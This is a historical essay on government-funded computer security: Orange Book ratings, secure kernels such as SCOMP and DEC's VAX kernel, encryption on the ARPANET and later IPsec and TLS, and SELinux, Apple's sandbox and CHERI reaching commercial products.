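By the late 1970s ARPA was helping to pay for at least four secure operating systems, including one by Ford Aerospace that put a security kernel into Unix and another at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Los Angeles team set out to prove mathematically that its kernel was correct and got through 35 to 40 per cent of it. DARPA and the NSA later sponsored further repairs to Unix, but the committee did not expect them to be complete and wrote that many customers "still choose freedom over safety".

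### The Orange Book and the bet on vendors

Steve Walker, who had managed security research at ARPA, moved to the office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. Government contractors had built most of the earlier prototypes, and few organisations could buy them. Walker wanted computer companies to build security into the products they sold to everyone. The government would publish criteria and rate the products against them.

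He first suggested an autonomous office within the NSA. When that failed, he proposed housing the rating centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President to stop it. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981, with Schell as deputy director, and published the Orange Book in August 1983.

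| Class | Main requirement | Example expected in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | Unevaluated products |
| C1 | Discretionary access control | Most established commercial systems, such as Unix |
| C2 | Auditing, and new files that contain no leftover data | Add-on security packages for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Secrecy labels and mandatory access control | A Honeywell system modified for military command |
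| B2 | A clearly defined formal model of the security policy | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | Multics, if Project Guardian had finished it |
| A1 | Formal proof that the specification fits the model | SCOMP and two other ARPA-funded systems |

The examples come from a draft of the criteria and a speech by Schell, both of which Lipner quotes. The military had paid for or ordered changes to every system given as an example for B1 or above. The centre's staff expected vendors to start at C2, where they could get their existing products rated, and then work up to higher levels. They nicknamed B1 "training wheels" for mandatory access control. They assumed that vendors would soon move on to B2 and above, and that customers would buy the resulting systems.

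Even A1 required proof only of the design, because proving the program itself was too slow. Judging by one early project, a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such people. At that rate, one person would take seven to 20 years to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, two experts in automated proof, called it a travesty to prove a design while leaving the running program unchecked. Peter Neumann, who had worked on Multics, replied in effect that proving the program was pointless if the design was wrong, and that vendors changed their products faster than anyone could prove them.

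Vendors soon found the ratings harder to get than they had expected. IBM's add-on package RACF was one of the draft's examples of C2, but in 1984 it received only C1. Lipner recalls that RACF left old data in newly created files because IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the computer too much. A competing package, ACF2, cleared the data and earned C2 at about the same time.

Later disputes were less clear-cut. Evaluators began to demand detailed design documents even for C2, and vendors hired people to write them for the evaluators rather than for their own engineers. In an online forum that both sides used, a 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

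### How far vendors climbed

The centre's records, which Lipner tabulates, show the outcome. The figures for 1990 come from Lipner's count of evaluations, which includes repeat evaluations of new versions, and from an NSA list of rated systems, dated October 1990, that the National Academies committee had.

| Class | Lipner, by 1990 | National Academies, October 1990 | Lipner, 1984–1998 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
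| C1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 13 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 3 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 76 |

The two sources' counts differ by one at C2 and by one at B1, but these differences are unimportant. After seven years, only three products were rated B2 or above. Two were general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, and the third was a secure local network. Military money had helped pay for the security of both operating systems before the Orange Book existed.

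"C2 by '92", the 1987 directive for federal agencies to use C2 systems, was a retreat from this ambition. Lipner thinks it worked, partly because most vendors had their standard operating system rated, so an agency buying a commercial system could hardly avoid getting a C2 product. But the centre completed more than half of its evaluations after the deadline. It completed between two and four a year until 1991, six in 1992, five in 1993, 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995, then between three and six a year from 1996 to 1998.

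The 28 evaluations at B1 are also less impressive than they look. Many were repeats, and by 1990 Lipner had concluded that commercial customers neither needed mandatory access control nor would use it. A rated product could therefore include a control that nobody used.

### SCOMP: the proof goes first

SCOMP continued after Project Guardian ended because ARPA took over the funding. Honeywell's government contracting division turned the terminal processor into a small computer with its own secure operating system, similar to Unix. In 1985 it became the first system to earn an A1 rating. The kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, with another 10,000 lines of trusted software outside it. The official proof tools were so slow and limited that the team had to do much of the analysis by hand.

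Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the systems and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, it asked its marketing staff how many more customers an A1 rating would bring than a B3 rating. They said A1 might enlarge the market by 5 per cent at best, so Honeywell gave up the formal proof and aimed for B3.

The mandatory controls stayed in the product, so a buyer comparing feature lists would have seen little difference. But Honeywell had dropped part of the assurance, which was expensive to produce and which few customers would pay for. This is broadly consistent with the lemons argument. In 2014 the defence company BAE Systems was still selling STOP, a descendant of SCOMP, which fits the prediction that controls that depend on government buyers will survive in products made for them.

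### DEC's VAX kernel, from plan to cancellation

DEC's security kernel for its VAX computers was a more serious attempt to bring A1 security to market, because DEC was a large commercial vendor and planned to sell the kernel for one of its main product lines. DEC conceived the project in 1981. A feasibility study the next year was favourable, and a research prototype was running by 1984.

The developers then had to turn the prototype into a product that could pass the evaluation. They kept their main machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network, so that nobody could insert a trap door like the kind Karger and Schell had planted. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with MITRE's 1,000 instructions. The team never completed the formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but was confident of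 an A1 rating.

Full testing at customers' sites began in late 1989 and went well technically. But the VAX model for which DEC had designed the kernel was by then slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office. Potential customers complained about this, and many of them were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations. DEC had plans to address these problems, but they would have cost more money.

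DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling it was a better business decision than living with an unprofitable product. Some of his colleagues believed there were enough buyers. DEC never put the kernel on sale, so nobody can check who was right, but Lipner's account has the advantage that he had to weigh the costs at the time.

### Which causes mattered

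Lipner blamed export rules as well as weak demand. He thought the controls on B3 and A1 systems would have interfered with many sales, even to close NATO allies, although the government was approving every application.

But export controls cannot explain the whole pattern, because vendors also avoided the B2 class, which the controls did not cover. In the mid-1980s, IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a form of Unix for personal computers, then gave it to Walker's new security company rather than continue to market it.

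The evaluations were slow. The centre finished about five a year around 1990, and a member of its staff told the committee, "We don't speed things up." Blacker, a set of encryption devices for a military network, spent five years under evaluation before it received its A1 rating. But vendors also put up with delays for the lower C2 and B1 ratings, which they evidently thought were worth having. Delay did the most damage at the highest ratings, where the work took so long that the hardware could become obsolete before it was finished.

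Government buyers were supposed to make up for the lack of civilian demand, but did so unreliably. One participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would ask for strong security when requesting bids, then waive the requirement or weaken it. This shrank the market, so each copy had to cover more of the development cost, and the higher price gave the next agency a reason to ask for a waiver. The same thing happens in the vendor's calculation above when the company stops believing in the mandate.

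Poor usability may be the most uncomfortable explanation, because it suggests that even the military did not want the product it had asked for. The Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment applied the Bell–LaPadula rules to email. Lipner reports that the result was almost unusable, and hard to use securely when people handled messages at several levels. The difficulty comes from the second rule, which forbids writing to a lower level than one is reading. An officer with a secret message open therefore could not send a routine unclassified reply.

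Designers could exempt "trusted" programs from the rules, and in practice they had to. A program that manages a shared printer, for example, handles documents at every security level, so it cannot obey the second rule. Somebody must then show that each exempt program is harmless, because the security guarantee depends on those programs as well as on the small kernel.

Mandatory access control did work in some places. Lipner cites informal reports that it was useful at the Pentagon's Multics data centre, where programmers with secret clearances built models for analysts who used them on top secret data. The work there followed a fixed pattern, unlike email. Poor usability and small demand explain what became of these systems better than export rules or slow evaluation do, since both problems affected classes B1 and B2 as well as the highest classes. A usable control can also disappear for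 reasons that have little to do with security, as happened when the owner of Multics decided to sell something else.

### Worse than Multics, or better than before?

In 2002 Karger and Schell concluded that computer security had worsened since their break-in. Companies and governments were connecting systems weaker than Multics to the internet, a far more hostile setting than the one for which Karger and Schell had judged Multics adequate. They argued that the DEC kernel and GEMSOS, a commercial kernel with an A1 rating, had shown that the technical problem could be solved. Vendors said that customers would not pay for strong security, while customers said that nobody had offered it in a mainstream product.

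Karger and Schell's complaint about missing protections is easy to check against the features they list, such as hardware that prevents data from being run as instructions. Their claim about kernels deserves more caution, because Karger had worked on DEC's kernel and Schell on GEMSOS, and there was no evidence that ordinary customers would accept either system.

Lipner also thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, but for nearly the opposite reason. He counts mandatory access control among the "blind alleys" into which it led researchers and vendors. That verdict looks harsh now that SELinux has brought such controls back, and his own decision to cancel the DEC kernel is easier to defend if mandatory access control was a dead end. He credits the Orange Book with one probable success. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings, and the features C2 required, such as discretionary access control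 and auditing, are common today. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

These judgements are compatible, because basic controls spread widely but strong assurance did not. A C2 rating was also a poor guide to how secure a product would be in use. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy disk drives disabled. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, and rated products fared no better than the rest. In 2014 the American successor to the rating centre announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features.

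## Encryption on the ARPANET and its absence from the civilian internet

A secure operating system protects a file only while the file stays on the machine. Once the file travels over a network, anyone who taps the line can read it unless the sender has encrypted it. The internet grew out of the Pentagon-funded ARPANET, yet its basic protocols send data unencrypted. The dates do not support the common explanation that the military network was secure and that companies discarded its security when they took over. If that explanation were correct, the internet would be the largest example of a control lost in the transfer from military to commercial use.

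### Baran's design and the network ARPA built

The first plan for a national computer network, which Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation wrote in 1964, included encryption. Keyed In's newsletter article *Edges and Ends* (2022) describes how the encryption would have worked. Baran wanted to encrypt every message, secret or not, so that spies could not tell which ones were valuable. The contents would stay encrypted from sender to recipient. Switches along the route had to read the address, so the network would encrypt addresses separately, and more cheaply, on each line between two switches.

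The ARPANET linked its first computers in 1969 with neither kind of encryption. According to Keyed In, the military sponsors promoted Baran's design, but encryption mattered little to the civilian researchers who built and used the network, and it would have complicated their work. They also did not expect the network to last. Alex McKenzie, who worked on it at the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), explains in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* that they thought they were building a prototype and somebody would later build a better one.

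Encryption therefore dropped out between the plan and the first version, while the Pentagon was funding the project. Commercial email reached the network 20 years later.

### A box at the edge of the network

Some military and intelligence users did want to send secrets over the ARPANET, partly because private lines were expensive. BBN designed a device for them from about 1973, with ARPA's money. It was called the Private Line Interface (PLI), and it stood between a classified computer and the network. It worked in four steps:

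1. The computer passed its message to a processor on the "red" side of the box, which handled readable secrets.
2. The red processor sent the text through a military encryption unit.
3. A second processor, on the "black" side, received the encrypted text and sent it over the ARPANET.
4. A PLI at the destination, loaded with the same key, decrypted the text and gave it to the receiving computer.

The address had to bypass the encryption unit because the ARPANET's switches needed to read it. This alarmed the NSA, since faulty or malicious software on the red side could use the same bypass to leak secrets a little at a time. Cosell (2015), in *Eyes on the Internet?*, recalls that he had to check the code for such leaks, and that at one meeting the NSA still refused to allow the device. Larry Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, replied that it was his data and he would simply declassify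 it, and the NSA gave way. Cosell wrote this some 40 years later, but his account fits the dates Steve Kent of BBN gives in *Network Encryption*, a 1996 collection of participants' recollections. Kent says the NSA approved the PLI for limited use in 1975 and a more sophisticated version in 1976.

The historians Quinn DuPont and Bradley Fidler call this approach "edge cryptography" and trace its history in *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017). With edge cryptography, when a clerk at one naval base sends a personnel file to a clerk at another, the file leaves the first clerk's computer in readable form, and a box encrypts it before it enters the shared network. A box at the second base decrypts it and passes it on to the second clerk's computer. If encryption were part of the protocol, the first clerk's computer would encrypt the file and only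 the second clerk's computer could decrypt it. Every computer that followed the protocol, including those at universities, would have this protection.

Pentagon documents confusingly called the PLI's method "end-to-end" encryption, although the "ends" were the PLIs themselves rather than the users' computers. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley* points out that a computer behind a PLI could send a file to a machine at MIT only if MIT had its own PLI and a matching key.

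Encrypting at the edge let classified and civilian users share one network without the civilians having to change anything. It also helped make an unprotected network acceptable to the military. *Eyes on the Internet?* (Belin, 2015) quotes a history of DARPA's projects that lists the PLI among the reasons the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military's communications, agreed to take over the ARPANET. But the encryption boxes protected only the users who had them.

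### Black-Crypto-Red and Blacker

Someone had to load the PLI's keys by hand, which becomes impractical on a large network. If every pair of *n* computers has its own key, the network needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, or 4,950 for 100 computers and 499,500 for 1,000.

BBN and the Collins Radio division of Rockwell worked on this problem between 1975 and 1980 through an experimental device called Black-Crypto-Red (BCR), which DARPA funded. It used a key distribution centre, a computer that shares a different permanent key with each machine on the network, so 1,000 machines need only 1,000 permanent keys. Before two machines communicate, the centre checks that they are allowed to and sends both the same temporary key, encrypting each copy with that machine's permanent key. Kent says that Kerberos, a widely used log-in system, later used the same model.

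BCR worked with TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses, and encrypted data with DES, a cipher the US government had published for civilian use. BBN tested it extensively in 1980 and 1981, then retired it. DARPA therefore had a working way to encrypt TCP/IP traffic with a public cipher before the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in January 1983. But the method still depended on a central organisation that every user trusted to hand out keys. The Pentagon could do this for its own network, but no organisation could do it for the whole internet.

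The NSA had meanwhile begun a more ambitious programme, Blacker, to connect computers that held information at different classification levels. The System Development Corporation and Burroughs built a demonstration version in the late 1970s. The contract for a finished product followed in the early 1980s, but the work fell behind schedule and the first devices entered service only near the end of the decade. Blacker eventually earned its A1 rating. BBN designed an updated PLI, the Internet Private Line Interface (IPLI), as a backup in case Blacker was delayed.

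### The military leaves the ARPANET

In 1982 the Pentagon planned a single Defense Data Network, with military-grade encryption for everyone on it. A senior official then asked for a review of other options, including DES for unclassified data and separate networks for classified and unclassified users. A working group from the Defense Communications Agency, the NSA and their contractors spent that summer comparing the options. The Defense Communications Agency's *Defense Data Network Subscriber Security Guide* (1983) describes the compromise it chose:

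| | Classified network | Unclassified network |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption on lines between switches | Military-grade | DES within the continental US, military-grade on lines abroad |
| Encryption between users' sites | Required, through an IPLI | Neither provided nor required |
| Protection of switches | Buildings secured for secret data | Restricted access in the continental US, secured for secret data abroad |

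Unclassified military users' messages would thus be encrypted on the long-distance lines but readable at each switch. The security experts who designed the network decided not to protect these messages all the way from one site to another, although they knew how to do so.

The classified side did not go to plan either. The guide estimated that the network might need as many as 970 IPLIs at 475 sites, but BBN delivered only a small number in the mid-1980s. Kent says in *Network Encryption* that the IPLIs "never saw real deployment".

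The military moved its computers off the ARPANET in 1983 because, Fidler told Xconomy, it had come to see the growing network as a security risk. Its unclassified traffic went to MILNET and its classified traffic to other networks. The researchers stayed on the ARPANET, which had never had built-in encryption, while the people who knew most about encrypting network traffic now worked on a different network.

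### What the commercial operators inherited

Civilian traffic moved from the ARPANET, which closed in 1990, to NSFNET and then, by 1995, to commercial operators. No encryption was lost in these moves because the ARPANET had none built in. Fidler (2017), in *Cybersecurity governance*, argues that the Pentagon had separated its work on networks from its work on network security, and had restricted the security technology to military networks. He calls its absence from the early internet "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise". On this evidence, encryption is a control that never transferred but stayed in products made for the government, as one would expect given its dependence on government buyers.

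There is one possible exception. In Warner and Rutkowski's *The Untold History of the First Cyber Moonshot*, Tony Rutkowski, an engineer and lawyer who worked on telecommunications standards, says that former ARPA director Stephen Lukasik told a closed congressional hearing in 2008 that he had secretly had the NSA encrypt all the lines the TCP/IP researchers used. If this is true, civilian users had some protection without knowing it and may have lost it when they moved to other networks. But Rutkowski is reporting someone else's testimony, and no other participant mentions such encryption. Encrypting the lines would also have left messages readable inside every switch.

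### Did the NSA keep encryption out?

Another popular account blames the NSA. It draws largely on remarks that Vint Cerf, who designed TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, made in an online discussion in 2014. *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start* (Leyden, 2014) reported that engineers had wanted encryption in the original specifications and that the NSA had been a barrier. TechCentral goes further, stating that US intelligence objected to a proposal by Cerf and Kahn, but its only evidence is a hint in a 1983 paper that Cerf co-wrote.

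Cerf's own words support a narrower claim. He said that in the mid-1970s he had worked with the NSA on a secure version of the internet that used classified cryptography, and that he "couldn't share that with my friends". He also said he would have used today's cryptography if he had had it. A reader quoted by Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start* objected that Cerf had not said he wanted to put the classified technology in the public protocols, and that publishing it with TCP/IP would have been "insane". The reader is right about the quotation, in which Cerf described having to keep a secret, not making a request that the NSA turned down.

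Other participants confirm that such classified work existed. In *The invention of what we now call NAT*, Cerf (2025) quotes Karl Auerbach, who belonged to a group at the System Development Corporation that built an encrypted network on top of an ordinary one in the mid-1970s. The network had separate encrypted channels for each security level and its own key management. Gilmore (2020), in *Formerly classified secure NCP and TCP systems*, quotes Auerbach as saying that the system was running a few years before the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP. More than 40 years later, he still did not know how much he was allowed to say about it.

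Secrecy therefore explains why civilian engineers could not copy the best military designs, but not why they used no encryption at all, since DES was public and BCR had shown that it could protect TCP/IP traffic. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had also published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, too late for the first TCP/IP program of 1975 but well before the switch in 1983. Public-key cryptography lets two people set up an encrypted connection without first sharing a secret key, which removes much of the need for a central distributor of keys.

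The evidence that the NSA obstructed civilian encryption is stronger for later years. In *Under the Radar*, Landau (2014) writes that the agency worked against securing private communications from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, although it occasionally helped. It then changed course and helped companies protect their networks. She attributes the shift partly to changes in the communications industry and partly to the Pentagon's new role after the Cold War, which together made the security of private networks a matter of national security.

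Landau also describes an earlier decision about telephones that closely resembles the ARPANET one. By the 1970s, 70 per cent of AT&T's transmissions went by microwave radio, which anyone with a receiver near the route could pick up, and the Soviet Union was listening to American companies. President Ford wanted secure microwave links nationwide. The Carter administration balked at the estimated cost of $1 billion to $2 billion and at giving the Pentagon control over private communications, so it paid instead for secure telephones for the government and its contractors. Here too the government protected its own secrets with special equipment at the edge of the network and left the shared network unprotected. Landau's evidence suggests that it did so partly to limit military power over civilian life, rather than simply out of neglect.

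### Cost and lack of interest

Encryption was expensive and required a lot of computing power. The government's first secure telephones cost $35,000 each in the late 1970s, according to Landau. Bellovin, an engineer who worked on internet encryption, explains in his talk *The Evolution of IPsec* that even in 1995 ordinary computers were too slow to encrypt all their traffic. Requiring every computer on the ARPANET to do so in 1983 would have been much harder. Optional encryption might have been feasible, but it would have been added only if someone wanted it.

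Xconomy quotes a participant named Denning on a proposal to have the protocols verify who was sending a message, which he compares to caller ID. He recalls that most people in the room opposed it because they thought users had a right to be anonymous. Verifying the sender is a different control from encryption, but the episode shows that the group could reject a security feature on principle.

In May 2026 several veterans of the early internet discussed the question on a mailing list about its history. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, Carpenter (2026) recalls that security sections became normal in internet standards documents around 1989, but that most were very weak for many years. The discussion's title is a stock sentence that authors used to avoid the subject. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, Carpenter and his colleagues saw simple attacks from about 1986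 and appointed their first network security specialist in about 1988.

Greg Skinner, quoted by Denny (2026) in the same discussion, thinks attitudes changed after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in November 1988. About a year after the worm, Steve Crocker became the first head of security at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes internet standards. He recalls suggesting that every standard be required to include a section on security, in a message quoted in another of Denny's posts (2026). Both men were recalling these events nearly 40 years later, but in both accounts civilian engineers began to take security seriously only after attacks had started.

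The military's experts could not have offered a complete solution either. Ricker (2026), who worked on computer security at MITRE, recalls on the same list a "cold-war" between people who trusted encryption and people who trusted secure kernels. His group concluded that neither was enough alone. Encryption protects a message on the line, but a spy can still read it on a poorly protected computer at either end.

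Skinner also notes that the US government treated internet technology much more liberally than cryptography. He suggests that the internet might not have spread so easily under the same controls. This supports Fidler's view that the missing encryption was a compromise. A version of TCP/IP with strong encryption built in would probably have needed an export licence, and the foreign universities that helped the network grow might have had to do without it.

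Cost and lack of interest best explain why the research network had no encryption in 1983, and secrecy made the problem harder to solve. NSA opposition and export rules mattered more in the following decade, when companies had begun to need encryption and computers were becoming fast enough to provide it.

### How encryption arrived later

The NSA also sponsored an open design for encrypting network traffic. Its Secure Data Network System project ran from 1986 to 1991, brought in commercial vendors and began publishing its specifications in about 1988. One specification, SP3, described how to encrypt individual packets, the small pieces into which the internet divides data.

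Rutkowski regards this programme as the real lost opportunity. He says in his dialogue with Warner that the government intended it to secure public networks and that the Clinton administration withdrew support in favour of TCP/IP. He had spent part of his career promoting the rival family of protocols that lost to TCP/IP, which he blames for a very wide range of later problems. But he is right that the work survived. Ran Atkinson, who wrote early drafts of the internet's own packet encryption standard, says in *Network Encryption* that its main component was "directly derived" from SP3. The civilian internet therefore received the NSA's design, through published documents, but not its devices.

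The IETF adopted the first version of that standard, IPsec, in 1995. Its designers hoped it would eventually protect all internet traffic without changes to applications. US export rules required a licence for technology that kept data confidential but not for technology that only verified who had sent the data. The IETF refused to weaken the encryption to satisfy these rules, but Kent writes in *NULL Cipher RFC 2410 to HISTORIC ???* that the rules were one reason IPsec kept an option to verify messages without encrypting them.

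The first version had a serious flaw, which Bellovin found while looking into a rumour that the NSA could break its encryption. All users of a computer might share one encryption key, and the standard did not require a check that a message had arrived unaltered. An attacker with an account on the receiving computer could exploit this as follows:

1. He sends a message to his own program on that computer and records the encrypted packet.
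2. He records an encrypted packet meant for another user.
3. He attaches the beginning of his packet, which contains the delivery instructions, to the contents of the other user's packet, and sends the result.
4. The computer decrypts the combined packet and delivers the other user's data to his program.

An attacker could alter packets, or record and resend them, without breaking the cipher. A message authentication code would have revealed the alterations, and sequence numbers would have exposed the resent packets. An earlier experimental system had included sequence numbers, but Bellovin persuaded the group to leave them out and later had to argue for restoring them. He blames most of the early mistakes on the group's lack of cryptographic expertise. Specialists in cryptographic theory had tried to warn the group but took little part in its meetings. The publication of SP3 had made the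 design available to civilian engineers, but they still needed people who understood how it could fail.

IPsec did not become universal. Its system for agreeing on keys, which began as an NSA proposal, had so many options that products from different vendors often failed to work together. Companies used IPsec mainly for virtual private networks, which connect offices or remote employees over the public internet. When one links two offices, a device at each office encrypts the traffic, much as the PLI did.

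The web's encryption came from the browser company Netscape. Its Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), later renamed Transport Layer Security (TLS), encrypts a connection between two programs, such as a browser and a bank's website. The network operators in between do not have to do anything, and the two programs can agree on a key themselves, so TLS spread without a military-style centre to distribute keys to every user. It still leaves the destination address readable, for the same reason that the PLI did.

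Encryption is now normal on the web, but for years many services offered it without switching it on for everyone. Google made it the default for Gmail in 2010, after discovering that intruders had been reading users' accounts. According to Landau, Yahoo and Microsoft followed only after October 2013, when leaked documents showed that the NSA was intercepting traffic between companies' data centres. Few customers had asked for strong security before then. The companies acted once the interception became their own problem, which fits the economic argument about who bears the loss.

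## Controls that reached ordinary products: SELinux, DES and GPS

Some controls that defence agencies paid for or helped to design reached ordinary customers. Android phones enforce access rules that began at the NSA, and for decades banks protected their customers' transactions with a cipher that the NSA had vetted. The Global Positioning System (GPS), which the Pentagon built, fits this pattern less well, because civilians gained when the Pentagon switched off one of its controls and never received another that would protect them now.

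### SELinux on ordinary computers

According to O'Reilly's *SELinux History*, the NSA worked with Secure Computing Corporation, a security company, during the 1990s on a more flexible form of mandatory access control. The Bell–LaPadula rules rank everything by secrecy, which does little to protect a company's web server from attack. SELinux can enforce other kinds of rules, mainly through type enforcement. Every running program has a label called a domain, and every file or device has a label called a type. A policy lists which operations programs in each domain may perform on objects of each type. A program can perform an operation only if both the policy and the ordinary file permissions allow it.

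If the policy lets a web server read only web pages, an intruder who takes over the server program still cannot open the payroll file. This holds even if he becomes "root", the user who can normally override every permission on a Linux machine.

The NSA released SELinux in 2000, and since 2003 administrators have been able to turn it on in the standard version of Linux (Samsung, 2018). Linux developers did not agree on a single security model, so they adopted a general framework that SELinux and its competitors could plug into, which let people use Linux without accepting the NSA's rules.

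Writing SELinux policies was harder than installing the software. The standard policy is meant to give every program only the access it needs, so administrators often have to adapt it to their own machines. In 2015 Lipner still saw little demand for products with mandatory controls. He named Red Hat's SELinux and Oracle's Trusted Solaris as surviving examples, and thought their use was limited to some specialised national security work. He was presumably thinking of computers that handle several levels of classified information, since Red Hat was shipping SELinux switched on for ordinary servers. Even so, he overlooked phones, where mandatory controls had already become standard.

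### How Android came to enforce it

The NSA turned to Android because government employees wanted to use mobile devices. Smalley (2012), in *The Case for Security Enhanced (SE) Android*, also cites Android's broad market and the need for better phone security. At the time, Android ran each app as a separate user and let it set the permissions on its own files (discretionary access control), so an app could leave them open to every other app. Several system programs also ran as root, so a flaw in any of them could give an attacker control of the whole phone.

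SELinux had to be adapted for Android, as Smalley and his NSA colleague Robert Craig explain in *Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (2013). Many phones used a file system that could not label new files automatically. SELinux normally assigns a domain when a program starts, but Android starts every app by copying a process that is already running. Apps also exchange data through a channel called Binder, which SELinux did not monitor. The standard Linux policy was too large for a phone and did not match the way Android worked. The NSA team wrote code for each of these problems and a small new policy that app developers and phone owners would never have to edit.

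Smalley (2014) gives the dates. The NSA published its version on 6 January 2012, and Google invited it to submit the code three days later. Samsung began working with the agency in March and shipped the first phone with the software, the Galaxy S4, in April 2013. Google then introduced enforcement gradually, as the Android Open Source Project describes:

| Android version | What SELinux did |
|---|---|
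| 4.3 (July 2013) | Logged forbidden actions but allowed them |
| 4.4 (October 2013) | Blocked them in a few crucial system programs |
| 5.0 (2014) | Blocked them everywhere, in more than 60 domains |

The logging stage let engineers find out what the rules would break before anybody's phone stopped working. Under the current requirements, a phone with Android 17 must enforce SELinux in every domain, including those the manufacturer has added. The manufacturer must not let owners or app developers configure it, so owners have no switch to turn it off. The Android Open Source Project also requires existing apps to keep working and forbids any visible message when SELinux blocks something, so most owners never learn that the control exists.

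### Did it hold?

Smalley and Craig tested their version against seven published exploits that gave an attacker root access, and against flaws in three popular apps. They had written the policy before reading about any of these attacks. Their test of GingerBreak, an exploit that criminals had already used in malware, shows how the control works. Each time SELinux stopped the exploit, the testers granted the missing permission and let it continue:

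1. GingerBreak tried to read information about a system program that manages storage cards. SELinux refused.
2. It tried to open the channel through which it could send that program a malicious message. SELinux refused.
3. The system program, now under attack, tried to run GingerBreak's code. SELinux refused.
4. The code tried to create a command line with root powers. SELinux refused.
5. With all of these permissions granted, the attacker got a root command line, but SELinux still gave it no more access than he had started with.

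A flaw in Skype left users' chat logs, contacts and home addresses in files that any app could read. The new policy gave each app and its files a separate category, a feature taken from multilevel military security, so other apps could not open them. The software added 136 kilobytes, or less than 0.1 per cent, to the main system image of one test phone.

The developers ran these tests themselves, using attacks that were not designed to get around SELinux. Smalley and Craig acknowledge that it cannot protect against most flaws in the Linux kernel itself, or against an attack from the separate processor that runs the phone's radio. They also note that hobbyists wrote many root exploits to modify their own phones. A control that protects an owner from malicious apps can therefore also prevent her from modifying her phone.

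### Apple's sandbox

Apple's phones and computers use different access controls that also came out of defence research. *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (Watson, 2013) traces them to TrustedBSD, a framework that Watson helped to develop for the open-source operating system FreeBSD. DARPA funded work on the framework from 2001 to 2004, and the US Navy funded further work until 2007, including an adaptation to Apple's OS X.

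TrustedBSD adds roughly 250 checkpoints to the kernel and lets companies write their own policy modules rather than imposing a fixed security policy. When a program tries to write to a file, for example, the kernel checks every installed module that has a rule about writing, and any one of them can block the write. FreeBSD included the framework in 2003 as an experiment that users had to compile into the kernel themselves. Early versions slowed the system even when nobody was using the checkpoints. The developers reduced this slowdown until FreeBSD could include the framework in its standard kernel in 2009.

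Apple considered two other methods before adopting TrustedBSD for OS X in 2007 and for the iPhone in 2008. It used the framework to build a sandbox, which confines an app to its own files and a limited set of services. Apple imposed the sandbox on the iPhone when it opened the App Store, so developers wrote their apps to work inside it. Many existing Mac programs relied on being able to open any file, so Apple at first let Mac developers decide whether to use the sandbox. It did not make the sandbox compulsory on the Mac until 2012, and then only for programs sold through its own store.

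This difference supports the prediction that controls have trouble surviving when they break applications. Both products came from the same company and used the same framework, but the one without many existing programs got the stricter default. Hobbyists have still escaped the iPhone's sandbox many times, using "jailbreaks" that exploit flaws elsewhere in the system.

Apple adopted the checkpoints but wrote its own rules instead of using FreeBSD's module, which enforced the Pentagon's secrecy rules. Apple's rules identify files by their location, such as a particular folder, which Watson thinks suits programmers much better than labels. He attributes the framework's wider success to constant attacks over the internet, faster hardware and open-source release. FreeBSD's licence lets companies use the code in commercial products without restriction. One of the first to do so was Secure Computing,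 then a competitor of the company whose researchers had written the code.

### CHERI, a control that needs new chips

DARPA also paid for a more radical attempt to revive old ideas. Neumann and Watson (2010) describe the start of this project, in which SRI International and the University of Cambridge set out to revisit the best secure designs of the previous half century, including Multics. The project produced CHERI, a processor design that limits which parts of memory a program can reach.

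In an ordinary program, a pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. A CHERI pointer also carries a starting address *b* and a length *n*, and the processor lets the program use it for an address *a* only if *b* ≤ *a* < *b* + *n*. If a program has set aside 100 bytes for a name and an attacker supplies 101, the processor blocks the write of the last byte. The program cannot increase this length itself. This stops the buffer overflows that Multics had largely avoided and later systems reintroduced.

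Software cannot add this protection to an existing chip, and programs usually have to be recompiled to benefit. Arm, whose designs are in most phones, built a prototype called Morello with support from the British government and began sending it to researchers in 2022. By 2025 smaller companies such as Codasip and SCI Semiconductor were offering CHERI designs for embedded devices, but no mainstream phone or PC had the protection. A chip maker that adopts CHERI must bear costs that Google and Apple avoided by changing only software.

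### DES, improved and weakened

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher to protect the civilian data the US government was collecting. Only IBM responded. The Bureau could not evaluate IBM's design itself, so it relied on the NSA. A modified version of the design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

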